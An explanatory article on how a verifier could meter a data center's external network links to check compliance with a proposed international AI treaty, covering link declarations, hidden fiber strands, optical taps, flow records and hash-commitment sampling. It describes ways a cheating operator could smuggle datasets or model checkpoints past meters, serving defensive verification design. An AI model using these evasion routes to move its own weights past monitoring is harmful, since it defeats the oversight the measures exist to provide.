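# Monitoring a data center's external links for dataset uploads, checkpoint exports and cross-site training

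## What monitoring a data center's external links is meant to show

A data center is a building, or a cluster of buildings, full of networked computers. Monitoring its external links means measuring how much data crosses the cables between the site and the outside world, in which direction, when, and between which endpoints. Network engineers do this every day to find faults and bill customers. In the last few years, AI governance researchers have considered using the same measurements to help check whether a state or company is keeping to an agreement about AI. The largest AI models are produced at sites with thousands of specialized chips, and some ways of breaking such an agreement would involve moving a lot of data into or out of one of these sites. No known agreement requires this monitoring, so the case for it rests on engineering estimates, small experiments and experience in other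 fields.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would limit large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. Runs are measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication). New runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Large concentrations of AI chips would have to be kept in monitored facilities. The paper's example of a large concentration is more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

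Suppose one of the two states reports a data center with 200,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) and declares that the site only answers requests to an existing chatbot. The other state has meters on every cable that leaves the site. One night the meters record 60 terabytes coming in. The data could be the dataset for a forbidden training run that is about to begin, but it could also be a backup, a move from one storage provider to another, or a customer's large video archive.

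### The parties and the two networks

The operator owns or runs the monitored data center, and the verifier checks it. (Technical papers usually call the operator the "prover".) A declared site is one the operator has reported and opened to monitoring, and an undeclared site is one it has not reported. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the verifier two separate tasks: accounting for how the known data centers use their computing power, and making sure that nobody has hidden others. Meters at a declared site help with the first task. They might also produce a lead on a hidden site if traffic flows to an address that nobody can explain, but most of that search would have to rely on satellite images, chip tracking and informants.

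An external link is any connection that carries data across the site's boundary. Engineers call the traffic on these links north-south traffic, with incoming data called ingress and outgoing data called egress. The internal network carries east-west traffic, between machines inside the site. Cankaya's *Research Note*, an essay last updated in April 2026, discusses where to put network taps, devices that copy or relay the traffic on a link so that someone can record or check it. In its rough division, external links carry users' requests, the model's answers, diagnostics and administrators' logins. One part of the internal network connects the chips to each other so that they can work as a single machine, and another connects them to storage, which holds datasets and saved models. So in ordinary operation, the bulkiest data in AI development stays on the internal network and crosses the boundary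 only when someone moves it.

### Tokens, weights, gradients and checkpoints

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. What it has learned is stored in its weights, a list that can contain billions or even trillions of numbers. To set the weights during training, computers feed the model a batch of text, measure how badly it predicts each next token, and calculate a small change to each weight that would reduce the error. The list of these changes is called the gradient. It has one number per weight, so it is about as big as the model. The computers adjust the weights and repeat the cycle with a new batch, usually many thousands of times. When thousands of chips share the job, each group processes part of the batch, and in the standard method all the groups must combine their gradients before any can continue.

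From time to time the operator saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. The weights alone are enough to run the model. A full training checkpoint also holds the optimizer state, a set of running statistics that the training program needs to resume where it stopped. Inference is the use of a finished model, which takes in a user's tokens and outputs its own without changing its weights.

Training needs to move far more data than inference. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, has a gradient of about 1 terabyte. Sending one token to a chatbot user takes about 250 bytes by Cankaya's count, nearly all of it overhead rather than the word itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using this difference. A group of, say, 128 chips would have fast connections among themselves and a very slow connection to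 everything else, which could carry inference tokens but not gradients.

### Sizes, speeds and times

File sizes are measured in bytes and network speeds in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits. Many people confuse the two units because their abbreviations differ only in a capital letter, with GB for gigabyte and Gb for gigabit. A terabyte (TB) is a trillion bytes, and a petabyte (PB) is a thousand terabytes. The transfer time in seconds is the size in bytes times eight, divided by the speed in bits per second. For 60 TB over a 100 Gb/s link, the time is 4.8 × 10¹⁴ bits divided by 10¹¹ bits per second, or 4,800 seconds.

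| Amount of data | 1 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s | 600 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 80 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 60 TB | 5.6 days | 13 hours | 80 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 1 PB | 93 days | 9.3 days | 22 hours | 3.7 hours |

These times assume a link that carries nothing else and loses nothing to overhead, so a real transfer would take longer. The 1 TB row matches the weights of the 500-billion-weight model. Sixty terabytes is about the size of 15 trillion tokens of plain text, at four bytes a token. A petabyte is a round figure for a collection with a lot of images or video.

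*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives 100 Gb/s as a typical speed for a single link at a data center's edge. The 600 Gb/s column is Cankaya's estimate of the total external traffic of a 200,000-GPU data center that serves a language model (the "example site"). Using throughput figures released by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, he estimates that a standard block of 256 GPUs produces 385,000 output tokens per second. At 250 bytes per token, that is 0.77 Gb/s per block, and the site has just under 800 blocks. His cost estimate for the monitoring equipment allows for real traffic 100 times higher.

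Even at the lower figure, the example site would send out about 6.5 PB a day. A 1 TB model sent over the same cables would add less than 0.02 percent to the day's total, so a verifier who looks only at daily totals has little chance of noticing it.

### Three transfers and the violations they could point to

A large dataset coming into a site that supposedly does only inference could mean that the operator is preparing an undeclared training run, or one above the agreed limit. If each GPU at the example site sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second (about 40 percent of an H100's rated speed), a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take the whole site roughly three and a half hours. A verifier who reads the meters once a week could learn of the upload days after the run had finished.

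An outgoing checkpoint could mean that the operator is moving a model to an unmonitored site. The operator could then train it further there, which is easier with a full training checkpoint, or run it without following any conditions the agreement puts on its use. Scher and Thiergart consider monitoring every running copy of a model critical to many policy goals. One approach they find promising is to use strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data center, and to monitor that data center closely.

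Site synchronization, the repeated exchange of model updates with another site, could mean that the operator has split one training run between several places. If two sites each do 6 × 10²³ FLOP of work on the same model, each stays below the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, but the model has received 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher and Thiergart worry that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, and that a ban on large runs would give cheats a strong reason to work that way. The traffic can be lighter than the size of a gradient suggests, because in low-communication training, groups of chips work alone for many steps and rarely exchange updates.

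Each of these transfers can be legitimate. Companies upload data for permitted work, copy each new model to all the sites that serve it, and continuously synchronize databases between cities. An operator could also commit a violation without any external transfer, by doing a run entirely inside the data center on data already there. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the tap on external links in their design does not directly prevent covert computation, but is meant to stop the operator from getting the results out unnoticed.

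### Possible, actual and forbidden transfers

A verifier might claim that a transfer was possible, that it occurred, or that it broke the agreement. People easily confuse these claims, but each requires different evidence.

A verifier needs only the capacity of the links and the length of time to show that a transfer was possible. A 100 Gb/s link can carry 1.08 PB in a day, so 60 TB could have come in. Most large sites have that much capacity, so showing that a transfer was possible does not by itself incriminate an operator. The calculation is more useful for ruling transfers out. If all the links together could not have carried 60 TB in the period, then no upload of that size came over them. This is the reasoning behind a bandwidth cap, a limit on the rate at which data can cross a link. It holds only if the verifier knows about every link and nobody carries the data in on hard drives.

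The verifier needs a record from the meter to show that a transfer occurred. The record can establish that 60 TB came in over a certain cable on a certain night, but showing that those bytes were training data is harder, particularly if the traffic was encrypted. Cankaya and colleagues would close part of this gap by having the tap compute hashes of the traffic, which are short codes that change if the data changes. The verifier could later pick a hash and require the operator to produce the matching data inside a secure facility, which would check the data without showing it to the verifier.

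Whether a transfer breaks the rules depends on facts that the link's traffic doesn't reveal. For example, an operator may be allowed to send a checkpoint to a declared site that serves customers but not to an undeclared site, and a dataset upload may be for an approved training run or a banned one. The verifier therefore has to compare the transfer with the rules and the operator's declarations, and sometimes inspect whatever is at the other end of the link.

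Baker and colleagues borrow an approach from nuclear non-proliferation that could resolve some of the uncertain cases. An agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and the parties could presume that it hides a substantive one. If an operator refused to produce the data matching the 60 TB, that would count as a breach even if nobody learned what the 60 TB contained. The rule would need some allowance for honest mistakes, because large organizations sometimes lose track of their own data.

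### How the proposal developed

Metering external links was a late addition to the literature on AI verification. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) described ten ways to detect unauthorized training and unauthorized data centers. These included satellite images, energy monitoring, inspections and chips that report their own use, but not link meters. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart noted that joint monitoring of the traffic in and out of a data center could reduce improper movement of weights, but they left the idea outside the scope of their report.

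In 2025, Baker and colleagues gave network taps a much larger role, making them one of six largely independent layers of verification. The other five are security features in the chips, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies. However, their taps sit mainly between AI chips, where a verifier could compare the traffic with the computations that the operator has declared. Taps there are more informative than taps on external links, but harder to install.

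In his essay, Cankaya argues for starting at the boundary instead. The operator's instructions, inputs and results must all cross the edge of the site to travel between the operator and the chips. They cross on a few fiber cables, which carry far less traffic than the network inside. He argues that, in theory, a verifier who could capture and screen all of this traffic perfectly would need no other taps. He ranks the external boundary as the strongest starting point, largely because taps there would be cheap, and puts the storage network next. His argument assumes that the site has no other connection to the outside. He leaves open how much hidden information an operator could send through a tapped cable, and calls this the most important unknown in deciding whether boundary taps are enough on their own. The 2026 paper by Cankaya and colleagues proposes a specific device based on this idea,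 which is still at the design stage.

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China appears to have proposed meters on data-center links. The AI dialogue and incident channel they agreed on in September have no enforcement or verification mechanisms, as War on the Rocks pointed out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). At the November summit in Shenzhen, President Trump rejected any global regulation of AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

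## Declaring every external link and checking that none is missing

A meter measures the traffic on one link. If the example site has twelve cables to the outside world and the verifier has meters on eleven, the operator can bring in 60 TB on the twelfth, and the records from the other eleven will look normal. Any conclusion from the meters therefore depends on the link declaration, the operator's list of all the site's external links. The verifier needs a way to check that this list is complete.

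Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. Their design needs a tap on every external link, and they assume that someone physically monitors the building, but they don't try to solve how to find secret communication devices. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya puts the equipment for tapping all of the example site's external links at $885,000, or about 0.01 percent of the cost of such a data center. That figure excludes the physical security needed to stop the operator from running a cable around the taps, and this security could easily cost more than the taps.

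### Where the site ends

The two parties first have to agree on where the boundary is. For a single building that the operator owns, the obvious choice is the outer wall. Cankaya and colleagues instead put the boundary at the router that connects the data center to the company's long-distance network, so everything beyond it counts as outside, including the company's own peering sites (places where it exchanges traffic with other networks). The router is a good place to measure traffic, but searching only there would miss a hidden cable that bypasses it. A verifier could put the meters at the router and still search the whole wall.

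On a campus with several buildings, the parties can draw the boundary at the fence or around each building. If they draw it at the fence, the cables between buildings are internal and need no meters, but the verifier has to make sure that none of them branches off underground and leaves the campus. Drawing it around each building makes the search simpler, but the cables between buildings then need meters, and those cables carry the heavy traffic between chips when the buildings train a model together. Cankaya estimates that taps on that kind of traffic would cost 0.2 to 1.5 percent as much as the data center. The fence is probably the better choice if the operator controls all the land inside it. If a public road runs between two buildings, the cable under the road should count as an external link, since someone could splice into it where the verifier has no right to look.

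External links are harder to check when the data center is a hall rented inside a shared facility, because the building may have dozens of tenants, each with its own cables to the outside. The boundary has to be the wall of the rented hall, so even a ten-meter cable to a neighboring tenant counts as an external link, since the neighbor can forward the data anywhere. The verifier also needs access to rooms that the operator doesn't control, so the landlord has to be part of the arrangement, and other tenants may object.

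The last case is two distant sites that work as one cluster, an arrangement Microsoft already uses. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues describes a cluster as a set of interconnected chips, so the two sites might count as one cluster when counting chips. For metering, they are better treated as two sites, because nobody can guard hundreds of kilometers of cable, but the verifier can put a meter at each end and check that the two records agree.

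These choices are partly political. Cankaya's working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, leaves the size of the monitored unit to negotiation. It suggests that the unit could be as small as a few hundred chips for inference, while training might need a boundary around the whole cluster.

### What the operator declares

Link declarations have no standard form. The following items would cover the ways data normally enters and leaves a data center.

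| Item | What the operator states | Why the verifier needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Cable entries | Where each cable passes through the boundary, with drawings | Any other opening with a cable in it is a discrepancy |
| Fiber strands | How many strands each cable has, and which are lit | The operator can put unlit strands into use later |
| Wavelengths | Which colors of light each lit strand carries | A meter on one wavelength misses the others |
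| Carrier | Which company owns or runs the cable | The verifier can compare the carrier's records |
| Far end | The address and the equipment at the other end | It shows where the data goes first |
| Capacity | The highest rate that the installed equipment allows | It limits how much could have crossed in a given time |
| Purpose | For example, customer traffic, backups or a link to a named site | The verifier can ask about traffic that doesn't fit |
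| Management and backup connections | Administrators' separate lines and emergency routes | They are easy to forget, and may bypass the main router |
| Radio and satellite equipment | Antennas, mobile modems and optical transmitters, including spares | They need no cable through the wall |

Management connections let administrators reach the machines when the main network has failed, so engineers often keep them separate from it. They matter despite being slow by data-center standards, because even a 1 Gb/s line could carry a 1 TB model out in a little over two hours.

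### Why unlit strands count

A fiber strand is a glass thread about as thin as a hair, and a link usually uses two strands, one for each direction. A strand is lit when a transceiver (a device that converts electrical signals to light and back) at one end is sending light through it to a receiver at the other. Most of the cost of a new cable is digging the trench, so companies tend to install far more strands than they currently need.

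Suppose a cable at the example site has 144 strands. The operator has lit six pairs at 100 Gb/s each, just enough for the site's estimated 600 Gb/s, and 66 pairs remain unlit. The operator can light another pair in minutes, without digging, by plugging in a transceiver at each end.

A single undeclared pair of fiber strands running at 800 Gb/s could carry more than all the declared traffic of the example site. It could bring in 60 TB in ten minutes or send out a 1 TB model in ten seconds. Cankaya cites a forecast that manufacturers would ship about 49 million 800 Gb/s transceivers in 2026, along with 22 million of 1.6 Tb/s. Some transceivers spread their signal over several strands, but others need only one pair.

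Long-distance equipment can carry much more traffic by sending many wavelengths through the same strand. With 40 wavelengths at 400 Gb/s each, for example, one pair would carry 16 Tb/s, about 27 times the example site's traffic. So it matters where on a lit strand the verifier puts the tap. A passive optical splitter, which diverts a fraction of the light, copies every wavelength if it sits on the strand before the equipment that separates them. A meter on a single router port would miss a wavelength that the operator had added beside the declared one.

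The verifier therefore has to treat an unlit strand as a possible link. It is safest to cut the spare strands back outside the boundary, but operators need some of them for repairs and growth. They could instead leave the ends in a locked panel under the verifier's seal, perhaps with light detectors that raise an alarm if a signal appears.

### Checking the list

The verifier can begin by walking the building's boundary and comparing every duct, pipe and cable opening with the drawings. At each cable entry, inspectors count the fiber strands and follow them to the equipment. They can measure an unlit strand by sending a pulse of light into it and timing the reflections, which show roughly how long the strand is and where it has joints. If the operator has declared that a strand ends in a panel 200 meters away but the reflections come from 30 kilometers away, the declaration is wrong.

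Many facilities also have a meet-me room, where the carriers' cables end and technicians connect them to customers' equipment with short patch cables. Inspectors need to check this room closely because one patch cable can turn an unused strand into a working link. They can photograph the panels and compare them with the photographs on the next visit.

Carriers' records are an independent check on the operator's declaration, since a carrier normally knows which circuits it has sold and where they end. They would be most useful against a company that is deceiving its own government. For an agreement between rival states, Cankaya's working paper assumes the worst case, in which the government and all its domestic companies are colluding. A carrier could then leave a circuit out of its records as easily as the operator could leave it out of the declaration.

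An inspection shows the state of the site only on the day of the visit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of verification methods, considers inspections usable today but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Under the working paper's plan, the verifier would therefore continuously monitor the outer perimeter, the cabling of its own taps, the people who enter and the devices they handle, and any suspicious radio or acoustic signals. It would check seals and optical components at random during occasional visits. The radio and acoustic sensors would send the verifier only an alarm, so that they could not leak the operator's secrets.

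The declaration also has to be updated regularly, because data centers constantly replace equipment. A verifier who treated every new cable as a violation would soon lose the operator's cooperation. A sensible rule would require notice before anyone adds or moves a link or breaks a seal, except in emergencies, which the operator would report immediately. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect inspectors to do intensive work at the start and then return intermittently. The return visits could be random, or they could follow a request to change the hardware or a challenge from the verifier.

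Whistleblowers and interviews with staff could also reveal a hidden link. Baker and colleagues caution that the value of both depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are, and whether they can lie convincingly in an interview. A secret fiber link may need only a few accomplices, though a secret training run that uses it would probably involve more.

### The nuclear precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a similar problem at nuclear facilities. It has to know how a plant is built before deciding where to put its instruments, and be sure that no material leaves by a route it doesn't know about. States with comprehensive safeguards agreements give the agency design information about each facility, including its layout, its purpose and how nuclear material moves through it. Inspectors then visit the facility to check that it matches this information. The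 state must report relevant changes, which inspectors can return to check. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA monitors over 700 declared facilities, so states have accepted this sort of access on a large scale.

A link declaration could follow the same procedure. The inspectors would learn the layout, choose places for the meters, and return when something changed. Starting while a data center is still under construction would help, because the ducts are open and visible then.

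The physical comparison is much less favorable. An undeclared route for nuclear material may involve pipes, shielding and handling equipment, which take time to install and are hard to disguise. A fiber is thin and cheap, gives off no radiation, and can share a duct with hundreds of legitimate ones. Someone could pull a new cable through an existing duct in a day, so inspections at intervals that suit a reprocessing plant would be far too infrequent.

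The IAEA also keeps accounts of declared material, so if some of it leaves through an unknown pipe, the accounts may eventually show a shortage. Copying a model leaves the original on the operator's disks, so an inventory of the site won't show anything missing. Inspectors of a data center therefore have to rely more on the link declaration being complete than the IAEA relies on the design of a nuclear plant, even though fibers are harder to find than pipes.

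### Does metering every link reveal every transfer?

The argument for relying on the meters has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The boundary encloses all of the declared site's AI chips and the storage they use.
2. The link declaration includes every cable that crosses the boundary.
3. Large amounts of data cannot cross the boundary over a network except through these cables.
4. Every declared link has a meter that covers the whole link and never stops working.
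5. Therefore, the meters record every large network transfer into or out of the site.

The conclusion follows if all the premises are true, so the dispute is about how well a verifier can establish each of them.

An operator might move some of the chips to an annex outside the boundary, where they could have their own connections. Inspectors can detect this by counting the chips. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who do this and set up security cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips stay in their data centers. Counting works best if the parties draw the boundary around whole rooms or buildings, so that a missing rack is easy to notice.

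The claim that no cable is missing from the declaration is the weakest part of the argument. Harack and colleagues consider it relatively easy to prevent wired communication, but they are discussing a facility with no outside connections, where any outgoing cable would be suspicious. An ordinary data center has hundreds of legitimate strands, and the inspectors would have to find the one that doesn't belong. Repeated visits help less than they would if their results were independent. With an independent 30 percent chance per visit, five visits would find a hidden fiber with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. But a cable behind a wall that the inspectors don't open on the first visit will probably still be hidden after the fifth.

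Taps inside the site can partly compensate for a missed external link. Suppose the verifier also monitors the storage network, and 60 TB of new data appears there although the external meters recorded no such arrival. The data might have come on hard drives, or a program inside the site might have generated it, but the operator would have to explain where it came from. Harack and colleagues describe such an arrangement, with checks at the edge of the data center and around smaller groups of machines inside it. To move data over the network undetected, the operator would have to get past at least two checks.

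Data can also travel without a cable. Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic about this case, because a verifier would have to account for every meaningful electromagnetic signal. But most of the exotic methods are too slow for large transfers. Among the fastest that Cankaya found in published experiments was one that picks up radio signals from a computer's memory, which reached about 1,000 bits per second at a distance of three meters in the laboratory. At that rate, a 1 TB model would take about 250 years to transmit. Such a channel could still carry a short command or a password, which may matter for other parts of an agreement.

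A purpose-built radio transmitter can be as fast as a management line, and a laser pointed out of a window might be faster. Radio sensors should detect the radio link if they cover its frequencies, but they would miss the laser, so the verifier also needs cameras and a check of windows and roofs. If the site has no legitimate wireless equipment, any strong signal is suspicious, and Cankaya thinks jamming would be cheap.

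Meters fail, and technicians disconnect equipment. If a meter goes silent for 20 minutes, an 800 Gb/s link could carry 120 TB unrecorded. For small data centers in shipping containers, Harack and colleagues suggest that losing contact for more than an agreed number of seconds could automatically trigger a new inspection. The same rule could apply to a meter on a cable, although an inspection can't recover the missing record. A second meter on the same link, with a separate power supply, would make gaps with innocent causes rarer, so any remaining gap would be more suspicious.

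How much certainty the verifier needs depends on what the operator stands to lose. Cankaya's working paper assumes an operator who wants to cheat undetected. Such an operator may be deterred if the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. On this view, inspections have to make a hidden fiber too risky to install, even if they wouldn't find every one. That seems a reasonable standard for a company that could lose its license, but it is less reassuring when a state believes that one secret transfer could give it a decisive advantage.

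### Where the data goes after the far end

Even when every link is declared and has a working meter, the verifier cannot be sure where the data ends up. Many of a data center's links end at a carrier hub, a building where dozens or hundreds of networks connect to each other. If a checkpoint leaves the example site for such a hub, the verifier knows only that it has traveled perhaps 40 kilometers to the hub. From there it could go to a declared site, a customer, or an undeclared data center in another country.

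Destination addresses may not distinguish a checkpoint export from ordinary chatbot answers. Cankaya explains that a company usually ends the encrypted connection with its customers at its own edge locations, which are closer to the users, and then passes their requests on to the data center. For traffic routed this way, the meter at the site would show an edge location as the destination of a chatbot's answers, and it could show the same destination for a checkpoint sent to a server there. Cankaya considers the complexity of the networks beyond the building irrelevant to the tap. That is correct if the goal is to capture everything that leaves, but the complexity is very relevant if the verifier also wants to know where a model went.

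A second meter at the hub would help only if the data passed straight through. The operator could store the checkpoint there for a week and then forward it in small pieces, mixed with other traffic. Tracing it would require access to the hub's storage and to other companies' links, and few of those companies would have agreed to monitoring.

The parties could reduce the problem by restricting where large transfers may go. Customer traffic could keep using the carrier hubs, while checkpoints and datasets would have to use dedicated links between declared sites. The verifier could then compare how many bytes left one site with how many arrived at the other, and require the operator to explain any large transfer to a hub.

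Matching byte counts at the two ends of a link don't prove that only the declared site received the data. An optical splitter along the route could send a second copy elsewhere without changing either count. The splitter would weaken the light reaching the declared site, so the verifier could record the signal strength when the link is new and investigate a sudden drop. If the operator installed the splitter before that first measurement, there would be no drop to detect, which is a good reason for inspectors to be present when the link is built.

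## Measuring the traffic that crosses the boundary

With a complete link declaration, the verifier can attach equipment to every cable, but must choose how much to record. A byte count is easy to collect and reveals little about the operator's business, but it can't distinguish a dataset from a video archive of the same size. A full copy of the traffic would answer most questions, but no state would give one to a rival. Most of the technical work is therefore on ways to let the verifier check the full traffic without ever receiving it.

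### Counters, flow records and taps

Every router port has a byte counter for each direction. Engineers typically read it every few minutes and subtract the previous reading. Since the counters already exist, using them costs almost nothing. The readings reveal how busy the site is and how its use changes over the day, which might interest a competitor but is hardly a trade secret. However, the operator owns the router and could change its software to report lower numbers. To detect this, the verifier can compare the readings with those at the other end of the cable or install a separate meter.

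Flow records add the endpoints and times. Networks carry data in packets, usually of up to 1,500 bytes. A router can group the packets that travel between the same two addresses for the same application and write one record per group, listing the addresses, the start and end times, and the number of bytes. The counter shows only a rise in traffic for the 60 TB that arrived one night, while the flow records might show that all of it came from one storage provider between 1:10 and 2:30 a.m.

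Most large routers can produce flow records, so the added cost is mainly for storage and setup. To reduce the workload, many routers examine only one packet in 1,000 and multiply the result by 1,000. This is accurate enough for large transfers. A 1 TB model fills about 670 million packets, of which the router would examine about 670,000, giving a sampling error of roughly 0.1 percent. Flow records reveal more about the business than counters do, because they effectively list the operator's customers, suppliers and partner sites. The operator could also alter the records on its own router. Even accurate records show only the next address, so they can't rule out that a carrier hub forwards the data elsewhere.

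A passive tap is an optical splitter with a receiver behind it. The splitter might let 90 percent of the light continue and divert 10 percent to the verifier's equipment. It needs no power, so the link keeps working if that equipment fails, but the loss of light makes the link slightly less reliable. Cankaya concludes from Meta's data on the optical links in its data centers that a 90/10 split would measurably increase failures across a large fleet, and he prefers 95/5 where the receiver can read the fainter signal. A passive tap captures everything on the fiber, so how much it exposes depends on what the verifier is allowed to take away. The operator would have to tamper with the equipment behind the splitter to falsify the tap's record.

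An active tap receives the traffic and sends a fresh copy onward. It captures the same content as a passive tap, but can also change the form in which the traffic leaves. Permitted traffic can contain small hidden signals that a meter would not detect. An active tap can remove many of them by putting the traffic into a standard form, though Cankaya and colleagues expect some to remain.

Relaying adds a short delay, which Cankaya considers negligible next to the 10 to 100 milliseconds a model needs for each token. Reliability is a bigger concern, because traffic stops if the relay fails. He estimates that one 256-GPU block earns about $100,000 a day. If every link at the example site went down, the operator would lose about $54,000 a minute, so it would want a spare relay for each link. It would also want splitters before and after each relay to check that the verifier's device isn't altering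 its traffic.

| Level | What it records | Added cost at the example site | What it exposes | How the operator could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte counter | Bytes in each direction per interval | Almost none | How busy the site is | Change the router's software |
| Flow records | Endpoints, times and bytes | Storage and setup | Customers, suppliers and partner sites | Edit the records, or forward data through another server |
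| Passive tap | A copy of all traffic | About $820,000 | All readable content, unless only hashes leave the tap | Tamper with the equipment behind the splitter |
| Active tap | A copy of all traffic, which it also relays | $885,000 | The same as a passive tap | Tamper with the relay or with its reports |

The figure for active taps is Cankaya's estimate for 60 Tb/s, 100 times the site's estimated traffic. It covers 150 FPGAs (chips whose circuits the buyer can configure) at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers at $450 each. Passive taps could omit the transceivers that send the traffic onward, saving at most $67,500. Both figures cover only materials, not engineering or installation. For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, xAI's data center with 200,000 GPUs, cost about $9.3 billion.

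### What encryption hides and what it leaves visible

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. It barely changes the size of the data, so byte counters still work. Times also remain visible, as do addresses, which routers need to deliver the packets. An encrypted tunnel hides more because it wraps all the traffic between two points into one stream, so the flow records show only the two ends of the tunnel and not the machines behind them.

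When traffic is encrypted, the verifier can't read its content and so can't tell a model from a film. It is unclear how often traffic is encrypted when it crosses a data center's boundary. Cankaya's essay describes this traffic as often readable, because customers' encrypted connections usually end at the company's edge locations. The later paper by Cankaya and colleagues assumes that companies also encrypt their internal traffic, so packets are still encrypted when they reach the data center's router, and a gateway inside the building decrypts them. Practice probably varies between companies.

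Their design puts the tap just behind the gateway, where the data is readable. Everything on the outer side of the tap counts as outside the boundary, even if it is in the same building, so inspectors have to check that no AI chips connect there. The tap could also record encrypted data if the operator saves the keys. Once a connection has ended, its key no longer protects live traffic, so the operator can submit the key with the data when the verifier asks for a check.

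Saving the keys doesn't work if the operator never has them. Some chips contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that keeps keys secret even from the machine's owner. Cankaya thinks an active tap could act as an intermediary in such connections, but this would add complexity and slow them somewhat. A more ordinary problem arises when a customer encrypts a backup before uploading it. The operator can prove which bytes arrived, but neither party can tell what they mean. An agreement could require customers to deposit a key for any very large encrypted upload, although some would refuse and switch to another provider.

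### How hash commitments work

The hashes in these designs are 32 bytes long, however much data they cover. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same hash, or to work backward from a hash to the data. An operator whose data the tap has hashed therefore can't substitute other data later, which is why cryptographers call such a hash a commitment. Cankaya's working paper and the paper with his colleagues describe roughly the following procedure:

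1. The tap collects packets into groups of an agreed size and computes one hash for the contents of each group.
2. It sends the hashes to the verifier, who stores them with their time of arrival.
3. The operator keeps the original data, with a list of the file or conversation that each hash belongs to.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes and sends them to a sealed group of computers, normally inside the operator's own facility.
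5. The operator loads the matching data, and the sealed computers hash it again. If the data is missing or the hashes differ, the operator has failed the check.
6. The computers test whether the data fits the operator's description and the rules. For a chatbot's answer, they run the declared model on the same prompt and see whether it produces the same answer.
7. They release a short verdict to both parties and nothing else.

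If the 60 TB upload is divided into groups of 100 full-size packets, or 150 kilobytes each, the tap produces 400 million hashes, which take up 12.8 gigabytes on the verifier's disks. Suppose the operator says the data is a customer's video archive, but half of it is text for training a model. One randomly chosen group then has a 50 percent chance of containing text, and ten groups have a 99.9 percent chance of including at least one that does. A group may hold only part of a file, so the verifier might have to open several neighboring groups to identify the file.

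If a fraction *p* of the groups doesn't match the operator's description, *k* random samples will include at least one such group with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 percent of groups don't match, 3,200 samples are enough to detect this with 96 percent probability. The number of samples needed depends on the fraction that doesn't match and not on total traffic, so a larger site doesn't automatically need more checks.

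For a single model export, however, the false share can be very small. If the operator passes off 1 TB of weights as chatbot answers on a day when the example site sends out 6.5 PB, the share is 1 in 6,500. The verifier would need about 19,500 samples from that day for a 95 percent chance of opening at least one false group. The verifier could need far fewer if flow records show an unusually large transfer to one address, because it can then pick a few groups from that transfer instead of sampling the whole day.

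Operators would spend more on storage than on taps. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 GPUs sends out 1,260 PB a year, which would take €22.5 million of hard drives to store at early-2026 prices. At the example site's 6.5 PB a day, the drives for a year's traffic would cost about €42 million, not counting spare copies or the servers to run them. That is well under 1 percent of the cost of the data center. The storage cost could be much lower, because most of the volume is repetitive formatting that the operator could regenerate instead of storing.

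Hashes can reveal private text if each one covers too little data. Suppose each hash covers one packet containing one token in a standard wrapper. A typical model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so the verifier could hash all 200,000 possible packets in advance and look up every answer the chatbot gave. Hashing more tokens together makes this harder. Cankaya and colleagues assume an attacker with a chip as fast as those used for mining Bitcoin, which could try 5.2 × 10²⁰ possibilities in a month, enough to cover every possible sequence of three tokens. Ordinary text is more predictable than random tokens, so they estimate that the attacker could recover sensible phrases of up to about seven tokens. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing about 100 packets together. Larger groups also reduce storage. At a 100,000-GPU site, the verifier would collect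 200 PB of hashes a year with one hash per packet, compared with 2 PB with one hash per 100 packets.

The check on chatbot answers also has a weakness, because running the same model twice can give slightly different results. Chips round numbers differently depending on the order of their calculations. Operators could record the settings that affect rounding so that the sealed computers can round the same way. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring the difference instead. A device controlled by the verifier records commitments to the encrypted traffic, and the operator must later show that a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output well. The better the prediction, the less unexplained information the output can contain.

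### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

The tap handles the operator's secrets, so the operator will worry that a device built by the verifier could send out more than hashes. If the operator builds the tap, the verifier will worry that the hashes are false. Baker and colleagues describe devices that both sides have vetted, which would settle both worries if vetting could be thorough enough.

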